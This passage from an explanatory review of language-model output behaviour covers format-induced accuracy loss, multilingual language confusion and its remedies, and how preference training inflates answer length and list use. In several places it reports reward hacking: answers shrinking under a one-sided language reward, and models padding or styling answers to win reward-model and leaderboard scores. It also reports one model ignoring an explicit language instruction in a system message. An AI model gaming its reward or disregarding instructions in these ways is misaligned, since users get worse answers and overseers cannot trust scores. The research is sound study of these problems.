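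|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Sonnet lost no accuracy, and the other three models recovered most or all of their losses when they applied the format last. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that reached the token limit. The limit doesn't fully explain GPT-4o mini's loss, which was still 28 points when Fan gave it four times as many tokens.

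Fan's schema required a restatement of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of every step. Asking for the same items in ordinary prose lowered Haiku's score much less than the schema did, to 80.7%. Lee's schemas had only a reasoning field and an answer field, which may be why Haiku's accuracy did not fall with them. Fan also found a possible loss of accuracy for a stronger model on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.7's score on AIME problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of only seven answers in 133.

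Accuracy falls most when the format leaves no room for reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply only by calling a function, the model filled in the function's arguments without writing out any reasoning first. It solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text.

Lee and colleagues tested the same remedy with two separate calls, one to answer freely and one to reformat the answer. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. On reasoning problems, a hidden chain of thought gave a similar benefit in a single call but lowered accuracy in more cases.

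Asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered its writing score by 6.8 points without a chain of thought and 8.4 points with one, so the chain of thought didn't help. Without a chain of thought, writing first and converting to LaTeX afterwards reduced the loss to 0.5 points. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the lower scores weren't simply the judge model's reaction to the markup.

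### Valid JSON with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including one of their own, on extracting facts into JSON. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score. Its output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 46.9% of its objects matched the reference answer completely.

The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of individual values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on recorded meetings. All the models received the scans and recordings as text, so errors in processing images or audio can't explain the drop. The scoring is somewhat harsh, because it counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", and counts a correct list as wrong if the order differs. Singh's team also turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting.

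Constrained decoding can correct a value when only its type is wrong. In Chavan's tests, two small models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98". Once the decoder allowed only numbers, all the values on that receipt were correct.

The constraints didn't supply what a model had left out. Another task required one function call to search the web and a second to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter schema could have required the second call, but it couldn't have ensured that the email made sense.

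## Why do models answer in the wrong language, and what corrects it?

Models sometimes fail to answer in the requested language even though they can write it well. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this language confusion and describes three levels of it. On the sky prompt, which asks for three bullet points in French, full-response confusion would be an answer entirely in English. Line-level confusion would be two French bullet points and an English one. Word-level confusion would be a stray English word in a French sentence, as in "Les molécules de l'air scatter le bleu".

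Some foreign words belong in an answer. A Korean explanation of programming will probably contain "Python", and Japanese writers use English abbreviations such as "AI". Linguists call this natural mixing code-switching. A simple detector can't distinguish it from an error, which makes language confusion harder to measure and correct.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio's team at the AI company Cohere built a benchmark that covers 15 languages. It has 2,600 monolingual prompts, which should be answered in the language they are written in, and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, which are written in English but ask for an answer in another language, as the sky prompt does.

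A program called fastText identifies the language of each line. The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language. Answers that pass then go through a word-level check. For languages such as Arabic or Korean, this check looks for English words. For languages in the Latin alphabet, it looks only for characters from other scripts, so it would miss the English word "scatter" in a French sentence.

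These were some of the line-level pass rates in 2024:

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Llama 3 did not answer a single Korean prompt entirely in Korean. The stronger models had trouble mainly with complex cross-lingual prompts. GPT-4o answered entirely in the right language for 97.4% of the simple prompts in one dataset, but for 82.1% of the complex prompts written by human annotators. The complex prompts were also much longer, but the team found no clear link between length and language confusion.

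The position of the instruction mattered too. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the language instruction stood alone at the start or end of the prompt, but 69% of the time when it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

### How English-centred tuning causes confusion

A base model continues text, so it usually stays in the language of the prompt. On prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the base version of Llama 2 70B had a line-level pass rate of 98.5%, compared with 6.0% for the instruction-tuned version. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that post-training on mostly English data had taught the model to answer in English, and tested this by training the base version of Command R on different data.

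| Treatment of the Command R base model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| English SFT, then English preference tuning | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3% | 78.2% |
| Multilingual SFT, then multilingual preference tuning | 98.9% | 89.4% |

English-only training made monolingual confusion worse. Multilingual SFT data nearly eliminated it at line level, even though 90% of that data was still English. The multilingual data did not help with cross-lingual prompts, perhaps because the model mostly needs to learn to obey English instructions such as "Reply in French", and English data teaches that too. The result with five worked examples shows that the base model could already write in the requested language once it recognised the task.

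Preference tuning lowered the word-level pass rate, which the table doesn't show, from 96.2% to 90.9% with English data and from 95.5% to 93.4% with multilingual data.

### How newer models do

Whole answers in the wrong language have become rare in leading models, but stray words remain. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 14 commercial models translate English sentences into five languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. They kept only sentences whose reference translation contained no Latin letters, so any Latin letters in the output were probably errors. Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's and 5.07% of Qwen3-235B's. Qwen3-235B also put Chinese or Japanese characters where they didn't belong in 2.27% of its answers.

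The measured rate of language confusion depends heavily on whether a test counts English words as errors. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee et al., 2026) tested four small open models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. On average, 96.7% of answers were free of confusion when English words were allowed, compared with 63.3% when every English word counted as an error.

Sometimes it isn't clear which language the user wants. *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context* (Oh, Yoo and Oh) found that leading models were highly inconsistent when a prompt mixed English and Korean. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) studied users who switch language during a conversation. When a conversation in German, Chinese, Spanish or Arabic ended with a question in English, GPT-5 answered in English 95.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 7.7%. When an English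 conversation ended with a question in one of the other languages, both models nearly always answered in the language of the question.

Kim and colleagues then added a system message telling the model always to use the language of the user's latest message. Claude's figure barely changed, at 7.1%. Continuing in the language of the conversation is defensible when nobody has set a rule, but in this test the model did not follow an explicit instruction.

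### What happens at a confusion point

A confusion point is the position in an answer where the first token from the wrong language appears. Whether the model picks that token depends partly on a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible next token a score z, which sampling turns into a probability:

p(token) ∝ exp(z / T)

A low temperature T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Marchisio and colleagues give an example in which "the quick brown" has five possible continuations, and the probability of one of them, the Chinese word for "fox", rises from 3.3% at T = 0.3 to 14.1% at T = 1. In tests on six languages, Command R's word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% at temperature 0, where the model always takes the top token, to 86.5% at temperature 1.

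A low temperature helps only when the top token is in the right language. Zhang and colleagues looked at positions where Qwen3-8B had a wrong-language token among its likely candidates. That token ranked first in 56.74% of cases. Always taking the top token therefore reduced the share of the model's answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Yet a token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29% of cases.

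Part of the reason for the wrong ranking lies in how the network computes the scores. If h is the vector of activations at the end of the network and e is the vector it stores for a token, then

z = ‖h‖ · ‖e‖ · cos(h, e)

The cosine measures how well the token's direction matches the activations. The length of the token's vector, ‖e‖, multiplies the score by the same factor in every context. Suppose ‖h‖ is 10, a Hebrew word has a cosine of 0.50 and a vector length of 1.0, and a Chinese word has a cosine of 0.45 and a vector length of 1.2. The Chinese word scores 5.4 and the Hebrew word scores 5.0, even though the Hebrew word matches the activations better.

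In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common scripts. This imbalance can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many tokens with long vectors.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, traced the problem through the layers of Llama 3 8B, using a tool that converts each layer's activations into a guess at the next token. In the early and middle layers, most of the top guesses were English, even when the model went on to answer correctly in Arabic or Turkish. In correct answers, the target language overtook English in the last few layers, but this didn't happen right before the model switched to the wrong language.

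A single token can determine the language of the text that follows it. Nie and colleagues replaced the token at each confusion point, where the output switches to the wrong language, with the token that a multilingual version of the same model produced. The line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%.

They also scored neurons, the small units inside each layer, by how much each one raised the probability of the token at a confusion point. The most influential neurons were concentrated in the last layers, and most of them mattered much less in the multilingual version. Switching off the 100 neurons whose influence differed most between the two versions raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%, while accuracy on a language-understanding test fell from 46.4% to 44.9%.

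The edit worked unevenly, with only 40% of lines correct in Korean and 50% in Japanese, while the multilingual version reached 98.0% overall. Choosing which neurons to edit also required the multilingual version, and a developer who already has that version could use it instead. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about the cause than as a remedy.

### Retraining the model

Multilingual SFT reduces confusion, but it can damage other abilities. Choo and colleagues compared several methods on their four models, allowing English words. ORPO, listed in the table, is related to DPO but combines SFT and preference training in one step. General accuracy is the average score on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

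| Training | Answers without confusion | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% |
| SFT | 99.1% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), accuracy on English school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 59.4%. This drop may have more to do with the dataset than with the change of language, because SFT teaches a model to imitate everything about the example answers, not only their language.

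TLPO, the team's own method, changes the model only at confusion points. When an answer contains a wrong-language token, the method takes the 16 most likely tokens at that position and checks which would lead to the right language. Each candidate i, with probability pᵢ and reward Rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = pᵢ(Rᵢ − μ) / Z

where μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the advantages so that their sizes add up to 1. Suppose a Korean answer has three candidates: two Korean words with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a Ukrainian word with 0.5. If the Korean words earn 1 and the Ukrainian word earns 0, μ is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.4, +0.1 and −0.5. The Korean words keep their 4-to-1 ratio, which helps preserve the model's preferences among acceptable words.

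Choo's team also tried ordinary GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a clean answer and −1 for a confused one. The answers grew steadily shorter, and the team dropped the experiment. This looks like the reward hacking that other one-sided checks can cause.

When the team counted English words as errors, every method lowered general accuracy. Even TLPO lowered it from 58.2% to 56.2%, and only 77.6% of its answers passed. SFT made language confusion worse, cutting the share of clean answers from 63.3% to 47.2%. Banning English completely seems a poor goal for languages whose speakers use English terms.

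### Masking the wrong language

A token in the right language is nearly always available, so a decoder can block tokens in other languages, much as constrained decoding blocks invalid JSON. But a fixed rule would also block "Python" in a Korean answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the Language Confusion Gate, to predict from the model's final activations which kinds of script could reasonably come next. They took its training targets from the model's own top candidates, after removing the effect of vector length.

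The gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%. Translation quality stayed the same. Without the correction for vector length, the gate reduced the share with stray Latin letters only to 6.2%. ORPO did worse than the gate on this model and also lowered the model's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 61.4% to 57.3%.

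The gate suppresses some legitimate mixing. On sentences where the reference translation contained Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that used them fell from 46.3% to 25.9%, compared with 38.4% in the references. The gate also works only on scripts, so it would not intervene if a model answered the French sky prompt in English, because the two languages share an alphabet.

### The language of reasoning

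A reasoning model can write its chain of thought in English and still answer the sky prompt in French. The language of the chain of thought matters mainly to users who want to read or check the reasoning. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), models follow a language instruction far more reliably in the final answer than in the reasoning before it.

Reinforcement learning can encourage models to mix languages, because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalize switching languages during reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, mixed languages in its chains of thought. Its base model had learned mainly from English and Chinese text. For R1, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought, then added a reward for language consistency during reinforcement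 learning.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the reasoning more readable. Nature Asia reported that R1 still sometimes mixed languages and that DeepSeek had optimised it only for Chinese and English.

The reward must not let the right language make up for a wrong answer. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes CURE-Med, a medical system whose reward weights correctness at 0.65, language at 0.30 and format at 0.05. A wrong answer in the right language and format can still earn 0.35. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, avoid this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and, only then, adding up to half a point each for format and reasoning language.

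### Does reasoning in the user's language lower accuracy?

Forcing a model to reason in a language it wasn't trained to reason in usually lowers accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested this on s1-32B, a model that reasons in English by default. The high-resource languages in the table include French and Chinese, and the low-resource ones are Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. "Compliance" is how often the model reasoned in the language of the question.

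| Method | Accuracy, high-resource | Compliance, high-resource | Accuracy, low-resource | Compliance, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.0% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| System message | 90.3% | 71.4% | 79.3% | 6.2% |
| Prefix | 91.3% | 99.4% | 75.7% | 90.7% |
| Combined methods | 90.5% | 99.7% | 73.4% | 96.6% |

The change barely lowered scores in the high-resource languages but lowered them by 5 to 7 points in the others. A system message seemed harmless in low-resource languages only because the model nearly always ignored it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern in Yoruba, where models seldom followed instructions about which language to reason in and became much less accurate when forced to follow them.

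Smaller models can lose more accuracy when made to answer in the right language. In *LANG* (2026), a prompting method raised the language consistency of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 23.3% to 85.1%, but its accuracy fell by 11.3%. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that training on just 100 examples reduced the language mismatch, but accuracy still suffered.

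Longer training narrows the accuracy gap between reasoning in English and reasoning in the language of the prompt. Dobler and colleagues used GRPO to train nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, in eleven languages, and rewarded either English reasoning or reasoning in the prompt's language. When models were rewarded for using the prompt's language, 94.9% of their attempts used the language they had trained in. English reasoning was still more accurate, but by only 1.3 to 4.1 points on average, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

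These averages probably understate the difficulty, because they leave out what are likely to be the weakest combinations of model and language. GRPO can't reinforce reasoning in a language the model never uses, so the team excluded combinations where fewer than 2.5% of the initial attempts were in the target language. Even among the rest, English reasoning gave a small Gemma model a double-digit advantage on easy mathematics in some languages, including Spanish and Swahili.

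Training a model to use the right language doesn't have to make it less accurate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a language reward restored it with no loss of accuracy. Using the right language can even help a model answer questions about local culture, according to work reviewed in *Building Multilingual Bridges*.

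Making models larger doesn't seem to be enough to make them reason well in low-resource languages. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found that larger models understood questions in other languages much better, but still reasoned far worse in those languages than in English. Fine-tuning on a modest number of translated chains of thought helped much more than large-scale training in English. Until such training is common, a Swahili speaker who needs only the answer will usually get a more accurate one from a model that reasons in English and replies in Swahili.

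## Why are answers long and full of lists by default, and what happens when that is corrected?

Without its three constraints, the sky prompt is "Explain why the sky is blue." Thirty words would answer it, but a chat model often writes several paragraphs, with a heading, a bulleted list and some phrases in bold. Much of this habit comes from preference training, and it starts with a slight preference for such answers among the people who compare them.

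*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, the answers raters preferred averaged 79.6 tokens and the ones they rejected averaged 75.7. Lamparth and colleagues cite similar evidence from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A language model told to favour the longer answer matched 57.1% of the votes, where guessing would match 50%.

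### How training amplifies a small preference

The formulas for the reward model and the optimal policy show how so slight a preference can become a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time. A reward model that fits this exactly puts the two answers this far apart:

r(long) − r(short) = log(0.57 / 0.43) ≈ 0.28

The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(0.28/β), or about 17 when β = 0.1. If the SFT model wrote the two answers equally often, the optimal policy would write the long one 94% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction.

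*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression. A reward model reduces many qualities to one number, which reflects easily measured traits such as length and layout better than it reflects sound reasoning. Adding those traits is also the easiest way for the policy to raise its score.

### A reward for length alone

The best-known evidence on length comes from *A Long Way to Go* by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three preference datasets: general questions with human ratings (WebGPT), technical questions ranked by upvotes (Stack) and dialogues with synthetic preferences (RLCD). Answers got longer on all three, growing from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT.

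The team then sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained within the bands, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. The share that remained was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

Next they threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone:

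reward = 1 − | |y| / L − 1 |

Here |y| is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target somewhat above the SFT model's usual length. *LARFT* later used nearly the same formula as its distance reward to teach requested lengths, but in this case no user had asked for a length. The table shows how often a panel of raters simulated with OpenAI models preferred each kind of answer to the SFT model's. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

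| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| RLHF with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Reinforcement learning with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length reproduced nearly all of RLHF's improvement. In the last row, picking the longest of eight ordinary answers on WebGPT and RLCD gave more tokens than the length reward did but hardly any advantage, which doesn't fit the idea that the simulated raters simply preferred long answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. When they removed that penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64%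 to 51%. Part of what the length reward taught was therefore probably useful, but the experiment does show that the reward models of the time added little beyond a count of tokens.

### DPO lengthens answers too

Park and colleagues found that DPO also makes answers longer, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the Anthropic dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Its answers were about twice as long as those in the data, where preferred answers were only a few tokens longer than rejected ones. Lower values of β, which let the model drift further from the reference model, gave longer answers.

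One explanation, which Lamparth's team cites, is that DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), is a sum over tokens. If training adds 0.05 to the log probability of every token, a 100-token answer gains 5β and a 200-token answer gains 10β. When the preferred answer is long, training can therefore more easily widen the gap between its reward and the rejected answer's, which lowers the loss.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

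Models also pick up a preference for lists from raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data behind the Skywork reward models. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Figures like these can't separate the effect of a list from the other merits of the answer that contains it. So the team had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one trait, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions were therefore GPT-4o rewrites, and they differed mainly in that trait. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models and three LLM judges compared the same answers.

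The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the padded version in 60.1%. On lists, they disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, so their preference for lists accurately reflects what people chose, at least for short questions. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, because they tended to favour answers full of technical terms or broad claims where people did not.

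An earlier paper, *From Lists to Emojis*, found that preference models also favour emoji and other visual markers, and that training easily amplifies such preferences. Style can affect a reward model's scores so much that it picks the worse answer. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes pairs of answers that differ in length and in markdown, the marks that produce headings, lists and bold type. Lamparth and colleagues report that the top-ranked model on RM-Bench chose the better answer 89.0% of the time when style favoured it, 74.7% when style was matched, and 46.6%, which is below chance, when style favoured the worse answer.

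### Rankings that correct for style

Developers choose between models partly by rankings, so a ranking that rewards length encourages them to build wordy models. AlpacaEval's designers responded with the length-corrected win rate, which appears throughout research on instruction following. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the prompt and the difference in length, then calculate the win rate if that difference were zero. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, this correction raised AlpacaEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

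Closer agreement with Arena voters suggests that the judge model had been more biased toward length than the voters were. It doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias, because the voters also prefer longer answers. The correction is also incomplete. Lamparth's team cites a case where one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the length requested in the prompt changed.

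Chatbot Arena added its own correction, style control, in August 2024. It extends the Bradley-Terry model with terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · d)

Here s is a model's strength, d lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and γ holds the weight of each difference. Fitting s and γ to the votes allows models to be ranked by s alone. Length was the dominant style factor, and controlling for it changed the ranking considerably. One weakness of the method is that if a model's answers are longer because they contain more useful content, the fit attributes part of the content's effect to γ instead of s.

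In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but it had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. When the site added the version Meta had released to the public, it placed 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to voters. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the whole gap can't be attributed to length and emoji.

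### When a longer answer is better

Some of the preference for length is justified. A plan may help a user who asks how to improve their sleep more than a single sentence would, and an answer that covers every part of a question is usually longer than one that skips some. In research that Lamparth and colleagues review, reward scores rose with length when the added text was informative. For an uncorrected reward model, the rise levelled off after roughly 100 tokens.

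Removing length as a signal from the preference data can make good answers harder for the reward model to recognise. Singhal's team balanced its preference pairs so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. In a later test of the same method, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

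Bu and colleagues (2025), who ran that later test, built a reward model that uses the prompt to set how much length should count. A judge compared a policy trained on it with one trained on an uncorrected reward model. The new policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers of 228 tokens instead of 261. This is a single run, but it fits the idea that the right length depends on the question.

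Extra text also helps when it contains reasoning that the model needs. DatologyAI compared small models that answer questions about images, in eight areas of ability. Extra text without reasoning didn't improve accuracy in any area. Models that wrote out their reasoning beat the company's concise models in four areas at 2 billion parameters, but in only one at 4 billion. The result is only a rough guide to ordinary answers, because these were not chat models and the company sells the data curation that made its models concise.

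### Penalties, averages and edited reward models

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty for every token:

new reward = r(x, y) − α · |y|

Singhal and colleagues tried scaling the length penalty to the spread of recent rewards. Training failed on two of the three datasets, where the reward never rose. On the third, RLCD, answers shortened from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. Other changes to the reinforcement learning, such as a stronger penalty for drift, also limited length, but answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

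Park and colleagues derived the equivalent of a token penalty for DPO. For a pair in which A won, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] + α(|A| − |B|) )

The last term changes how much the model learns from each pair. At the start of training the first two terms are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.27, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73. So the model learns most from pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer, a choice that a bias toward length can't explain.

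With the length penalty, answers were much closer in length to the SFT model's. Park's team reports win rates up to 20% higher than those of ordinary DPO at the same length. Lamparth and colleagues object that this comparison is between runs with different values of β. With β held at 0.05, the penalty lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45%. Park's team considered that drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth's team calculates that it is significant.

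Another option is to replace the sum over tokens with an average. SimPO, a 2024 method from Meng and colleagues, does this and also drops the reference model π₀:

loss = −log σ( (β / |A|) log π(A | x) − (β / |B|) log π(B | x) − γ )

Here γ is the margin by which the winning answer's score should exceed the losing answer's. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.05 now adds 0.05β to an answer's score, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 200. However, no term in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead keeps DPO's reference model and separates out the part of an answer's likelihood that reflects verbosity. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance.

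Developers can also edit the reward model and leave the training method alone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, recorded a reward model's final activations for verbose correct answers to school mathematics problems and for concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the activations h of any new answer:

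h′ = h − (p · h) p

The reward is computed from h. Suppose each unit of h along p adds 0.5 to the reward. An answer whose h extends 4 units along p gets 2 points for verbosity, and one whose h extends 1 unit gets 0.5 points. After the edit, neither answer gets any points for verbosity.

On the same mathematics problems, some newer reward models showed the opposite bias, a preference for short answers. Fein's team gave five reward models a choice between a correct and an incorrect solution. An older model was right more often when the correct solution was padded to 477 words. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to avoid a preference for long answers, were right less often with the padded solution and sometimes picked a short wrong answer instead. The edit reduced both biases, and it lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, only from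 70.1% to 69.3%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, added the trait to the rejected answer and retrained the reward models to reject that answer. Disagreement with human judgments fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had already matched human preferences on lists, so the extra training made them penalize structure too heavily.

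### Rescaling rewards within a group

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that subtracting a penalty is the wrong operation. It pays the model for brevity regardless of quality, so a useless answer can earn more by becoming a shorter useless answer. In their tests, every strength of subtracted penalty made answers shrink quickly and lowered the task reward. Their method, GR³, multiplies instead:

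new reward = R / (1 + α · ℓ / ℓ̄)

R is the original reward (between 0 and 1), ℓ is the answer's length, and ℓ̄ is the average length in its GRPO group. The table compares GR³, with α = 0.33, to a subtracted penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens, for answers of 100 and 300 tokens in a group that averages 200.

| Original reward of both answers | GR³: 100 tokens | GR³: 300 tokens | Penalty: 100 tokens | Penalty: 300 tokens |
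|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

With the subtracted penalty, the shorter answer leads by 0.2 in both rows. Under GR³, it leads by 0.15 when both answers are good and by 0.02 when both are bad, so brevity matters mainly once an answer is good. Because ℓ̄ is the group's average, questions that need long answers aren't held to a fixed length limit.

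To set α, the team runs a short trial and picks the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. With a larger value, GRPO would train the model to avoid some of its best answers. The team also drops groups in which every answer reaches the top reward, since only length would distinguish those answers.

The chat experiments used real Chatbot Arena prompts and a Skywork reward model. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts from the same site.

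| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

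Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's Arena-Hard answers, while GR³ left it almost unchanged and scored slightly higher. Most of the improvement in score came from the training that both methods share, since GRPO alone reached 90.6. But the GR³ result shows that the model didn't need the extra 1,165 tokens per answer to reach that score. During GR³ training, the model's answers first grew, then shrank as the reward levelled off.

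### Shorter and more overconfident

All of these remedies target one trait. Lamparth and colleagues asked what happens to the others. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on public prompts, using the same Skywork reward model as Li's team and a subtracted penalty:

new reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They trained the model four times at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8, then measured its general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and with 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. On the open questions, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

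| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But on open questions, the model with the strongest penalty (λ = 8) was right much less often, and its stated confidence was higher. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was about 41 percentage points. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

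At λ = 0 none of these measures changed, so RLHF itself didn't cause the damage. At λ = 4 the changes were too small to be sure of with four runs.

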